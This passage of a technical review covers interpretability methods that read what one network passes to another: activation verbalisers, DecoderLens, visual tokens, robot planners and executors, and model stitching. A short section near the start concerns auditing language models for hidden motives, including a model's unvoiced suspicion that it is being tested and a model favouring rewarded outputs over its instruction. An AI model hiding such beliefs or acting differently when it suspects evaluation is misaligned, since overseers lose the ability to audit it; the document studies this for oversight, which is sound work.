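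In one of their experiments, Qwen3-8B guessed the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. The descriptions can't contain more information about the author than the text does, but they can put it in a form that is easier for the model to use. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model may not benefit from the descriptions.

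### Returning the translation to the original receiver

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions were right by using them to change what the original model's later layers receive, then checking the output. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They edited the description so that it was about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

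That edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The model had to give an odd number, but its system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, an edit that contained no reference to odd numbers, and added the resulting difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

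Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but point out that the state could still be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all of these would respond to the edit in the same way. The method is also imprecise. Replacing the activation in the couplet outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though a similar replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to hold the plan.

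The developers recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes rather than trusting individual sentences, and treating those themes as hypotheses to test by other means. They acknowledge that the verbaliser may infer more than the activation contains, that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and that some information may be impossible to put into words. Each description also takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

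They defend the method by arguing that an autoencoder's output can suggest a possibility nobody had thought to ask about, as it did with the Russian answers. A leading question can also cause an oracle to produce a made-up answer that fits the question. The verbaliser avoids this problem because it gets no question.

Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden beliefs and motives, which are what auditors most want to find. In the experiments on whether a model had an unvoiced suspicion that it was being tested, the descriptions tended to show fewer signs of suspicion when prompts were more realistic, as the developers had predicted. But a state that reflected only how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way, even if the model had not concluded that someone was testing it.

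## What does an encoder tell its decoder?

Training teaches the decoder in an encoder-decoder model to write a translation, a transcript or an answer from what the encoder passes to it. Researchers can therefore give the decoder an activation it doesn't normally receive and read what it writes, without training a verbaliser from scratch to interpret another model's activations.

### Reading earlier layers of the encoder

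The decoder's cross-attention normally reads only the encoder's last layer. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, gave an unchanged decoder the activations from an earlier layer instead. If $\text{Enc}_i(x)$ stands for the encoder's activations after layer $i$, and $f$ for the normalisation that follows the encoder, then

$$\text{DecoderLens}(x, i) = \text{Dec}\bigl(f(\text{Enc}_i(x))\bigr).$$

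Setting $i$ to the last layer gives the model's ordinary output. The logit lens doesn't work here because it needs a residual stream running from the activation to the output layer, and no such stream connects an encoder to its decoder.

Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Flan-T5, a language model with 24 encoder layers, for the capitals of all 193 members of the United Nations. For Colombia, the decoder of one model repeated the question when it read layer 8. It wrote "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá" from layer 12, "Colombians are a very friendly people" from layer 16, "Buenos Aires" from layer 19 and "bogota" from the last layer. When the question had normal capital letters, some middle layer gave more right answers than the last layer in all three models. When the question was in lower case, the last layer was always best. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that this is because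 the tokeniser splits 188 of the country names into several tokens in lower case, but only 87 with capitals. The encoder may need more layers to combine these tokens before it can retrieve the capital.

Intermediate layers can also help in image generators, where a text encoder passes the prompt to a network that draws the picture. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) found that images made from an intermediate layer consistently showed a requested attribute that images made from the last layer lacked. Its explanation is that each layer is a function of the one before, so an earlier layer contains at least as much information about the prompt as a later one. But the receiver also needs the information in a form it can use. Otherwise the embedding layer would work best, and Flan-T5 wrote only "What" from that layer.

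### An answer in the right format

Langedijk and colleagues trained a small model on a simpler task, reading a logical formula and writing truth values that satisfy it. The formula "not $d$ XOR not $a$" is true when exactly one of the two variables is false. When the decoder was given layer 3 of the encoder, it made both variables false, as if it were handling each "not" separately. When it was given layer 4, it correctly made $a$ false and $d$ true. Layer 3 was enough for formulas that just list facts, such as "$a$ and not $b$", but not for formulas with XOR. The encoder seems to work out what each symbol implies on its own before it combines the variables.

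Nearly all of the wrong answers were in the right format. The decoder wrote variables with truth values in the right order even when it received random noise. The format therefore comes from the decoder, and a well-formed answer is not evidence that the encoder passed on anything about the formula.

In this task, a decoder that chose at random among the 242 well-formed answers would satisfy a given formula 29% of the time on average. Answers decoded from the embedding layer and the first two encoder layers did no better than that. Answers from layers 3 and 4 did much better, which is evidence about the encoder. Nobody can count the possible answers in this way for a translation or a transcript, and it is easier there to mistake the decoder's fluency for information from the encoder.

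### One encoder, two decoders

The noise test was run only on the logic model, but decoders of speech models also produce fluent text that has little to do with their input. Langedijk and colleagues applied DecoderLens to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In one recording, the speaker said "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". The decoder produced no text from the first seven of the 24 encoder layers. From layer 14 it produced "tony i am glad you are here", and from layer 15 it produced the right sentence with "not news" in place of "not in use". The error was gone by layer 21. Most recordings in nine languages showed a similar progression.

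Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, used the same technique on a larger Whisper model with 32 encoder layers. When the decoder read layer 26, it transcribed a recording that began "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". The words "Yes, I need" probably reflect the encoder's activations, while the rest is a plausible way to finish the sentence.

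They also tested Qwen2-Audio, which attaches a different decoder, a general language model, to the same Whisper encoder. Given activations from earlier encoder layers, this decoder output "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language. The sentence may come from a dataset of acted emotional speech in its training data. A recording produces the same encoder activations in both models, so differences between their outputs must arise after the encoder. Given activations from about layer 27 to layer 30, Whisper's decoder repeated itself endlessly on around 60% of recordings. Qwen2-Audio's decoder transcribed accurately from each of the last five layers. The activations that sent Whisper's decoder into loops therefore contained the words, but in a form that decoder could not use.

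A decoder can also make little use of an ordinary message. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) estimated how much each translated word depends on the source sentence and how much on the words the decoder has already written. When they inserted a marker for an unknown word into the translation so far, a German–English model sometimes continued with fluent text unrelated to the source, and the source's contribution dropped sharply. In a multilingual model, the source's contribution was also low for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa. Langedijk and colleagues found that a different translation model's middle layers gave poor results for these two languages, while French, Italian and Dutch improved rapidly halfway through the encoder. The poor results for Zulu and Xhosa may reflect how little the decoder relies on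 the encoder rather than a lack of content in the middle layers.

The encoder can also supply an expected word in place of the spoken one. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 recordings containing an unlikely word, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit. Whisper wrote the more plausible word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the activations of one component at a time with activations from white noise. Changing an encoder component restored the spoken word in 130 of those 153 cases, and changing a decoder component did so in 126. They tried many components on each recording, so these counts show only that changing some component usually works, not that any particular one is responsible. Still, if the encoder represented only sounds, disrupting it should not make the transcript more faithful to them.

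A useful control for any lens of this kind is to give the decoder noise, or activations from an unrelated input, and discount whatever it still writes. For Qwen2-Audio, this would rule out the mention of children by the door.

### What image generators use from a prompt

In most image generators, the text encoder was trained separately and then frozen, so its messages aren't adapted to the network that draws the picture. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of these messages the generator needs in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. For each word in a prompt, they collected unrelated sentences with the same word in the same position and averaged the encoder's vectors for that word. The average still identifies the word and its position but contains no information about the rest of the prompt. In "a white box on a black box", the encoder's ordinary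 vector for the first "box" can include the fact that this box is white, and averaging removes that information.

Three recent generators received the averaged vectors, and a vision-language model compared the resulting pictures with ordinary ones. For most generators and sets of prompts, it judged the pictures from averaged vectors at least as good in 65% or more of comparisons. It judged the ordinary pictures at least as good in 70–90%. Human raters had no clear preference in about 60% of cases. The generators can evidently work out which box is white from the words and their order.

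They did need context for some prompts. When a prompt asked for writing in the picture, the averaged vectors did at least as well in only 24–37% of comparisons, partly because quotation marks change the vector of the word inside them. For prompts of about 400 words, the figure was 42–57%.

Two older generators with a different design, called a U-Net, failed almost completely, at 0.2% and 4%. To rule out the encoder as the reason, Spingarn and colleagues connected the older and newer designs to the same frozen encoder and compared them on a synthetic task. The newer design did at least as well without context as with it in 68% of cases, and the older one in 26%. So two decoders can receive the same message from an encoder and differ in how much of it they need.

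The newer generators' success is stronger evidence than the older generators' failure. The older generators may fail because averaged vectors are unlike those they were trained on, not because they need the missing context. That difference can't explain the newer generators' success, which shows that they can work without the context, although they might still use it when it is there. Giving them vectors with the wrong context, such as a "box" vector taken from "a green box", would test whether they do.

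### Connecting images to a language model

In many vision-language models, a vision encoder divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each. A connector converts these into vectors $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the language model receives them in front of the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_m$ of the words in the question:

$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_n, e_1, \dots, e_m\,].$$

From then on the language model processes the patch vectors, often called visual tokens, as it processes words. The connector can be as simple as a single matrix. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only a small connector in each of nine models, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. The language models had learned only from text, yet most of the combinations could describe images reasonably well. The connector must therefore produce vectors that a text model can already use.

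To find out what these vectors resemble, Krojer and colleagues ran about three million image captions through each language model and stored the vectors of the words at eight layers. They then looked for the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) to a visual token. For a patch showing a church clock, a close match was the vector for "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

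They compared this method, LatentLens, with two lenses that use only the model's vocabulary. They gave a judge model the patch and the five best words from each lens. The table averages the results over all layers of 15 models, including six that other developers had released.

| Lens | What it compares a visual token with | Tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Input embeddings of single tokens | 32% |
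| Logit lens | Output vectors of single tokens | 24% |
| LatentLens | Vectors of words in captions, from several layers | 68% |

The judge accepted a visual token if any of the five words fitted, even if the word described something elsewhere in the image. This standard is lenient, but it was the same for all three lenses, so the comparison is fair. The judge's decisions agreed substantially with those of human annotators.

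The logit lens does badly here because it interprets visual tokens through the output layer, which predicts what comes next. For a visual token in a picture of the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", as in the common phrase "couch potato". The logit lens describes how the token relates to one receiver, the output layer, and that receiver is not very informative for an image patch.

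On the six released models, LatentLens's results ranged from 86% for one 7-billion-parameter model to 33–35% for two of the larger ones. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the worst drops to a few caption vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension stopped these vectors from dominating the matches. Roughly 50–80% of tokens were then interpretable at every layer of the affected models, so the low scores had come from the comparison rather than the visual tokens.

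When visual tokens had just entered the language model, their closest matches usually came from its middle layers. In one model, most came from layer 8, and in another, visual tokens at every depth were closest to text vectors from layer 16. A visual token starts out more like a word the model has already processed in the context of a sentence than like an entry in its vocabulary. This explains why the embedding lens, which compares visual tokens only with vocabulary entries, misses so much.

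### What similarity shows about use

Two vectors can be very similar and still have different effects. Suppose a visual token is (10, 1) and the nearest caption word is (10, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.995. A receiver that reads the first coordinate gets 10 from both, but one that reads the second gets 1 from the visual token and 0 from the word. If the second coordinate determines the answer to a question, the caption word is a poor guide to the visual token's effect.

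We have some reason to expect similar vectors to have similar effects when the language model is frozen, because its later layers can respond to images only in ways they learned from text. But this is an inference, and Krojer and colleagues state that they have not studied whether their interpretations affect the model's behaviour. One could test this by replacing a visual token with its nearest text vector and checking whether the model still answers questions about that part of the image in the same way.

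### Answers without an image

A fluent decoder is also a problem in vision-language models, many of which will describe an image they were never given. *MIRAGE* (2026) found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and descriptions of real images. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57% to 75%.

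Such an answer can be right, because the answers to many test questions can be predicted from the wording. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) cites a finding that at least one leading model answered three quarters of the questions correctly without the images. A correct answer about an image is therefore weak evidence that the language model used the visual tokens. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, because nobody can tell from one answer what it was based on. This comparison still gives indirect evidence, because a model might use the image when it is there and guess the same answer when it isn't.

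Further training can change how a model responds to a missing message. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, two stages of training reduced how often ten base models answered questions when the image was blank or wrong, from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer answered questions about blank images. The remaining failures involved wrong images of the same general kind as the right one. The trained models also declined some questions with valid images.

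### Evidence that is present when the answer is wrong

If a vision-language model calls a red traffic light green, its activations may lack the evidence that the light is red, or they may contain it without the model using it successfully. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each happens. They gave LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, and examined the errors.

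Their probe applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's outline and calculates the share of wrong options that rank below the right one. If "red" outranks eight of the ten other colours at some token, the score there is 0.8. The probe averages the scores over the object at each layer, and a small classifier combines the layers to decide whether evidence for "red" is present. A second probe checks for evidence that the model has located the object. The visual tokens come before the question, so they can't contain any information from it.

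Together the probes scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen on labelled examples (chance is 0.5). They detected the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Since the probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. Let $u$ be the share of errors in which the evidence is really present, and $m$ the share in which the probes find nothing. Let $r$ be the rate at which they find nothing when there is nothing to find. Errors without evidence make up $1 - u$ of the total, and the probes find nothing in a fraction $r$ of those. So $m$ is at least $r(1 - u)$, which gives

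$$u \geq 1 - \frac{m}{r}.$$

Nobody can measure $r$ directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object in each image, and assumed that $r$ is at least as high as the rate at which the probes find nothing in these noisy images. This gave lower bounds on $1 - m/r$ of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, $m$ is 15.6%, so the bound implies that the probes find nothing in about 69% of the noisy images ($1 - 0.156/0.69 \approx 0.77$). They used a similar argument to get an upper bound, this time blurring everything around the object to emphasise it.

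The assumption about $r$ could be wrong. Fire hydrants are often red, so the language model may rank "red" highly at a hydrant's visual tokens even if the encoder passed on only its shape. The probes would then falsely indicate that the encoder had passed on the colour. Noise doesn't reproduce this situation, because it obscures the shape along with the colour. If $r$ were only 50%, the lower bound would be 69% for LLaVA but 40% for Qwen, so the conclusion that most errors occur despite the evidence is more secure for LLaVA.

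### Directing attention to the evidence

If the evidence is present but the model fails to use it, making it easier to use should correct some errors. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the object's visual tokens in every head of every layer by adding 2 to the attention scores before the softmax. This multiplies the weight on those tokens by about 7.4 relative to the others. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had detected the evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also turned just under 5% of right answers into wrong ones.

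This supports the diagnosis better than the probes alone do, because it shows that the probe results predict how the model responds to a change. But the images with detectable evidence may have been easier, and about three quarters of the errors on them remained. The method also requires someone to mark the object in advance, so it isn't yet a general remedy.

Strengthening a route shows that the model can use it, but not that it normally does. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes a similar limit on experiments that block attention between tokens, so it adds patches from a second input.

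### Can a probe show that evidence is unused?

Unlike the language model, the probes are given the outline of the object and the right answer to look for, and they combine evidence from every layer. The language model has to find the object from the question and retrieve its colour at a layer where later components can still use it. A successful probe therefore shows that the evidence was available to a receiver with this extra help.

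Evidence can also go "unused" in several ways. The model might never read it, read it from the wrong object, or read it correctly but give more weight to a prior expectation. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied images that conflict with what a language model would predict, and found visual information in the activations whether or not the answer followed the image. Replacing the activations at every position switched 60–84% of answers from the one supported by the image to the expected one, while replacing them only at the text positions switched at most 2%. So the information in the visual tokens does affect the answer in these cases, and a model that answers wrongly may have read the evidence but given it too little weight.

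A failed patch can be misleading too. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), probes could recover the order of coloured squares from the visual tokens. Swapping only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the model's answer about their order, but swapping wider strips that included the background did. A researcher who patched only the squares might have concluded that the model ignores their order.

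One could test whether a model used the evidence in an image it got wrong by removing that evidence and checking how the probabilities of all the answers change, not just the top one. Suppose a model gives "green" 60% and "red" 35% for the red traffic light. The test replaces the light's visual tokens, and any background tokens that carry its colour, with those from an image of an unlit traffic light. If "red" falls to 5%, the model was using the evidence, but something else outweighed it. If "red" stays at 35%, and the same replacement does change the answer on images the model gets right, the evidence can fairly be called unused.

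## What does a planner tell the part that acts?

A robot that picks up the wrong object may have planned to pick up the right one. If one network (the planner) decides what to do and another (the executor) controls the movements, a mistake can arise in the plan, in the movements, or in what the planner passes to the executor. Most recent robots of this kind use vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models trained further on recordings of robots at work.

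### Plans in words, marks and waypoints

In *RT-H* (2024), Belkhale, Ding and colleagues used short phrases such as "move arm forward" as plans. At each step, a model chooses a phrase based on the task and the camera image. The same model then turns the task, image and phrase into a movement. The same phrase can lead to different movements. Given "move arm forward", the arm tilted to grasp a napkin in one task and angled down to avoid a cereal dispenser in another.

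*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models for planning and acting. The planner receives a request such as "make me a vegetarian sandwich" and sends the executor a simpler command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The planner chooses a new command every second, or as soon as the user speaks. The command replaces the user's request in the executor's input.

Plans can also be spatial. In *VP-VLA* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues had the planner mark the camera image with a crosshair on the object to grasp and a box around the place to put it. In *GAE* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues had the planner output a few 3D waypoints, which an executor turned into a full movement.

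| System | What a person can read in the plan | What else the executor gets |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H | The rough direction of the next movement | The task and the image |
| Hi Robot | The next step | Images and joint positions |
| VP-VLA | Which object to grasp and where to put it | The instruction and unmarked images |
| GAE | A rough path for the gripper | The robot's own state and the shapes of nearby objects, without colour |

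The waypoints in GAE are readable, but they leave out part of the movement. When Liu and colleagues converted them directly into joint angles with a standard calculation, the robot did much worse than with the trained executor. The calculation ignores obstacles and is sensitive to small errors in the waypoints. The executor evidently adds information about how to reach the goal.

Wang and colleagues worried that their executor would treat the marks as noise, so during training they also had its vision-language model predict the marks' coordinates. This makes the coordinates decodable inside the executor but doesn't show that the executor's movements depend on them. The system succeeded in 53.8% of simulated kitchen trials, compared with 48.8% for a similar model without marks, which suggests that the marks help. A more direct test would be to move the crosshair to another object and leave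 the instruction unchanged.

### Does the executor follow the command?

Two of these systems passed a test of this kind. When people watching RT-H replaced its phrases with better ones, it succeeded nearly every time, even on tasks that need precision. It also followed phrases that were unusual for the task, such as one that moved the arm away from a jar it was supposed to close. When an expert typed the commands in Hi Robot, the executor carried them out with almost no errors. Both executors therefore use their commands, and many of the systems' failures came from choosing the wrong command.

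Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found the opposite problem in a model that writes a plan and then acts on it. On familiar tasks its plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. To reduce these failures, they generated several movement sequences for the same plan, simulated each one, and had a vision-language model choose the one whose outcome matched the plan. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks. The method works because one plan can lead to different outcomes, which also means that someone who reads the plan can't be sure what the robot will do.

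A plan can also match the action without causing it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes. Further training often improved the model's driving path even where its written reasoning was unchanged or worse. The paper calls reasoning faithful only if the scene affects the action only through the reasoning. By this definition, if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the camera shows.

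They consider this test impractical as a training objective, so they trained a critic to check whether the scene, the reasoning and the path are consistent with each other. They show that faithful reasoning must pass such checks, but a model can also pass them by rationalising a decision it reached in another way.

Their definition is stricter than we need for deciding whether the executor uses a command as a message. We only need to show that overwriting the command changes the action in a way that fits the new command. RT-H's executor would fail their definition because it relies on the image to work out how to move the arm forward, but people can still steer it with phrases.

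### Two ways to connect a backbone to an action module

Nobody can overwrite a plan this easily when it consists of hidden vectors. This is the case in π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, from NVIDIA. Each has a vision-language model as its backbone and a separate action module. The module starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a short series of movements. If $x_0$ is the noise and $x_1$ a demonstrated movement, training gives the module the mixture

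$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

and teaches it to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the change that leads from the noise to the movement. The module gets the instruction and the images only through the backbone's activations.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe how the two models make this connection. In π0.5, the action module runs alongside the backbone and shares attention with it. At every layer, the positions that hold the movement attend to each other and to the backbone's positions, so the module gets a new message from the backbone each time.

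In GR00T N1.7, the backbone turns the instruction and images into a set of vectors. The action module has 32 layers, which alternate between cross-attention to these vectors and self-attention among the module's own positions. A mask hides the language tokens except at every fourth layer (0, 4, 8 and so on), so only eight layers can attend to them directly.

### Where an altered instruction changes the movement

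In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi used patching to find out where language affects the action modules. They sampled 10,000 time steps from LIBERO-10, a set of recordings of ten simulated tasks, and altered the instructions in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a broader term, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that is not in the scene
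- deleting the whole instruction

They then patched the residual stream after the attention step in each layer and measured how the module's error relative to the recorded movement changed.

GR00T and π0.5 both responded strongly to reversed directions and weakly to rewording. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. Language affected GR00T mostly in its first ten or so layers, with peaks at layers that follow cross-attention. In π0.5, the effects were strongest in the first few layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the difference reflects how each model connects its two parts, but the models also differ in other ways.

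Error is always measured against the movement recorded for the original instruction. If "left" were changed to "right" and the robot correctly reached for the right-hand plate, its error would rise, just as it would if the change had confused the robot. The experiment therefore shows that directions influence the movement, but not that the models interpret them correctly. The weak response to absent objects is also ambiguous, because these simple scenes may be enough to determine the movement, whatever the noun is.

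### A small change with a large effect

Wulff and Cangelosi also compared the activations before and after each alteration using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs with similar activations before the change still have similar activations afterwards. In GR00T, reversed directions had some of the largest effects on the movement but barely changed the CKA score. For the other alterations, larger effects generally went with larger changes in the score. In π0.5, they did not find a clear mismatch between effect and score.

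Suppose the message is (10, 1), and the receiver reads only the second number, which is 1 for "left" and −1 for "right". A synonym that changes the message to (6, 1) moves it by 4 but has no effect. Changing "left" to "right" gives (10, −1), which moves the message by only 2 but reverses the movement. The effect of a change therefore depends on the directions that the receiver reads, not just on the size of the change.

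However, CKA doesn't measure the size of a change directly. If every "left" becomes "right" and every "right" becomes "left", the second number changes sign for every input, but the distances between inputs stay the same, so the CKA score shows no change even if the second number is very large. The change in GR00T may be small, as Wulff and Cangelosi suggest, because words for directions have similar embeddings. Or it may be large but uniform. Measuring the distance between each original activation and its altered version would show which.

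Most of these results come from attribution patching, the fast estimate based on gradients. Wulff and Cangelosi checked it against actual patches in some of the layers. For GR00T, the two correlated at 0.95, so the large effect of reversed directions is credible. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.09. In four of its layers, attribution patching estimated almost no effect from reversed directions, but actual patches showed a much larger effect. The actual patches in π0.5 support the importance of the early layers, but the finer pattern across layers is uncertain.

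The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret. The study's formula gives a patch a negative score when it brings the movement closer to the recording, but in its discussion the study interprets negative scores in late layers as evidence that the altered instruction helped.

### What the backbone's activations carry

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether a robot completes its task over a whole run. Without an instruction, π0.5 completed 6% of a set of tasks where the scene alone doesn't show what to do. When they replaced the backbone's activations with ones recorded while the model had the right instruction, it completed 80%, close to its usual 90%. The recorded activations also contained information from the images. In a more specific test, they edited the backbone only at the positions of the instruction. This restored the choice of goal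 in four of five models, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

Some of the information about the instruction in the backbone's activations has no such effect. A linear probe could identify the kind of prompt a model had received, such as an ordinary, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy. But π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 runs when the instruction was not to do it. Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that most of the models give language less weight than vision when the scene shows the goal. This conclusion fits OpenVLA-OFT better than π0.5. On tasks with clear visual cues, deleting the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 100% to 96%, but lowered π0.5's from 91% to 32%.

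In one experiment, researchers recorded the activations of π0.5's action module during one task and inserted them during another. In simulation, the model then followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. They repeated this on a real robot arm after moving the object 10–15 cm, and in all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position. They describe the inserted activations as a motor program tied to coordinates.

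But they inserted these activations in the last two of the module's 18 layers, at every position that holds the movement. This left the current scene almost no way to affect the output, so we would expect the arm to repeat the recorded movement. The experiment shows that the activations specify a location by the end of the action module, but the backbone's message may not specify one, because earlier layers of the module could have worked out the location from a message about the object.

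### Steering through internal vectors

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) made the first attempt to steer such models by changing their internal activations, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They studied OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which output movements as tokens and have no separate action module. They translated each MLP neuron's output direction into a list of words, much as the logit lens does. Then they chose groups of neurons whose words concerned speed or height and held those neurons' activations at a fixed value.

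In simulation, activating "fast" neurons in OpenVLA made the arm move 28% further on average than activating "slow" ones. On a real arm with π0-FAST, activating the "low" neurons lowered the arm's path. Activating the "slow" neurons made the predicted movements smaller, but Häon and colleagues didn't execute the altered movements in their speed tests. Activating the "high" and "fast" neurons gave results similar to the unmodified model's, possibly because its movements were already high and fast. Adding the same words to the prompt had a weaker effect than activating the neurons, and activating random neurons had little effect.

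The direction for "slow" can affect the movement even when the word "slow" in an instruction hardly does. But forcing neurons to a fixed value may produce activations unlike those the model normally has, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses these neurons to set its speed. There is also no layer where planning ends and control begins, since tokens for movements appeared among the top tokens for neurons in every layer, though most often in the last.

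### A plan inside a single network

A network can also plan without a dedicated planning part. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move. Its developers gave it no model of how the game works.

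Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction, if any, it would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Taken together, their predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Making the agent wait five steps before its first move made the predictions more accurate, as if the agent were using the time to improve its plan.

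They then altered the plan in levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 of these levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. If $g$ is the activation at a square and $w_k$ the probe's vector for prediction $k$, the edit is

$$g' = g + w_k .$$

They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with ones that used vectors from untrained probes.

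| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained | Agent's route: untrained | Box's route: trained | Box's route: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Untrained vectors also worked fairly often, though their results varied widely from one set to another, so just disturbing the short route is sometimes enough. The trained vectors did much better in every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed at squares they had not edited, and continued along the long route. The agent therefore seems to build on the altered plan, which a probe's success alone could not have shown.

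### What counts as the interface?

In the Sokoban agent, the same layers store the plan, revise it and help choose the next move, so no separate executor waits for a finished plan. We can still treat the activations after one update as a message. The next update receives it and may revise the plan, and the output layer receives it and picks a move. When the edits change the move, we can't tell which receiver caused the change, because the new move could come directly from the edited activations or from a plan that later updates rebuilt around them. Editing only the activations that the output layer is about to read, then checking the next move, would help distinguish these two cases. Planned rhymes in language models raise the same question, because a planned word can influence several later words.

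Even when the planner and executor are separate modules, the message depends on what the executor can read. In π0.5, the action module reads from the backbone at every layer, so changing the activations at one layer alters only part of the message. In GAE, the executor never receives the instruction, so information from the instruction can reach it only through the waypoints. RT-H's executor receives the task as well as the phrase, so someone who monitors only the phrases would miss anything the executor takes directly from the task.

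## Can a message from one network be understood by another?

When two networks are trained separately, neither is trained to produce activations that the other's later layers can use. Image encoders and language models are often trained separately at first, and then need a connector to join them. Researchers also join separate networks to find out how much their activations have in common, or to let language models exchange information without writing it out.

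### Model stitching

In model stitching, a researcher joins the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver), with a small map in between. If $f$ stands for the sender's layers, $g$ for the receiver's and $s$ for the map, the stitched network computes $g(s(f(x)))$. Training adjusts only the map, usually to make the stitched network give the right answers. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's original error.

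Without a map, stitching would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. But a powerful map could learn the task by itself, so researchers usually make it linear and apply the same matrix at every position in the image or text.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers for image classifiers and called the joined convolutional neural networks "Franken-CNNs". They wanted to know whether networks with different weights capture different information or only appear to. They found that some early layers of a place-recognition network were compatible with AlexNet, a well-known object classifier.

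Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) extended the method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, stitching them at any layer raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. The error rose by at most about 5 points when the sender had learned its features without labels. Some stitches reduced the receiver's error, for example when the sender was trained on 25,000 images and the receiver on 10,000. Stitching in an untrained sender raised the error a lot, especially at later layers, so the map was not solving the task alone.

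### Similar geometry and usefulness

Stitching is a receiver-based test because differences between activations count only if they affect the receiver's performance. CKA, the geometric measure that Wulff and Cangelosi used on robots, ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, but it counts other differences even if they don't matter to the receiver. For two sets of activations $\phi$ and $\sigma$, its linear version is

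$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \text{Cov}(\phi, \sigma) \rVert^2}{\lVert \text{Cov}(\phi) \rVert\,\lVert \text{Cov}(\sigma) \rVert},$$

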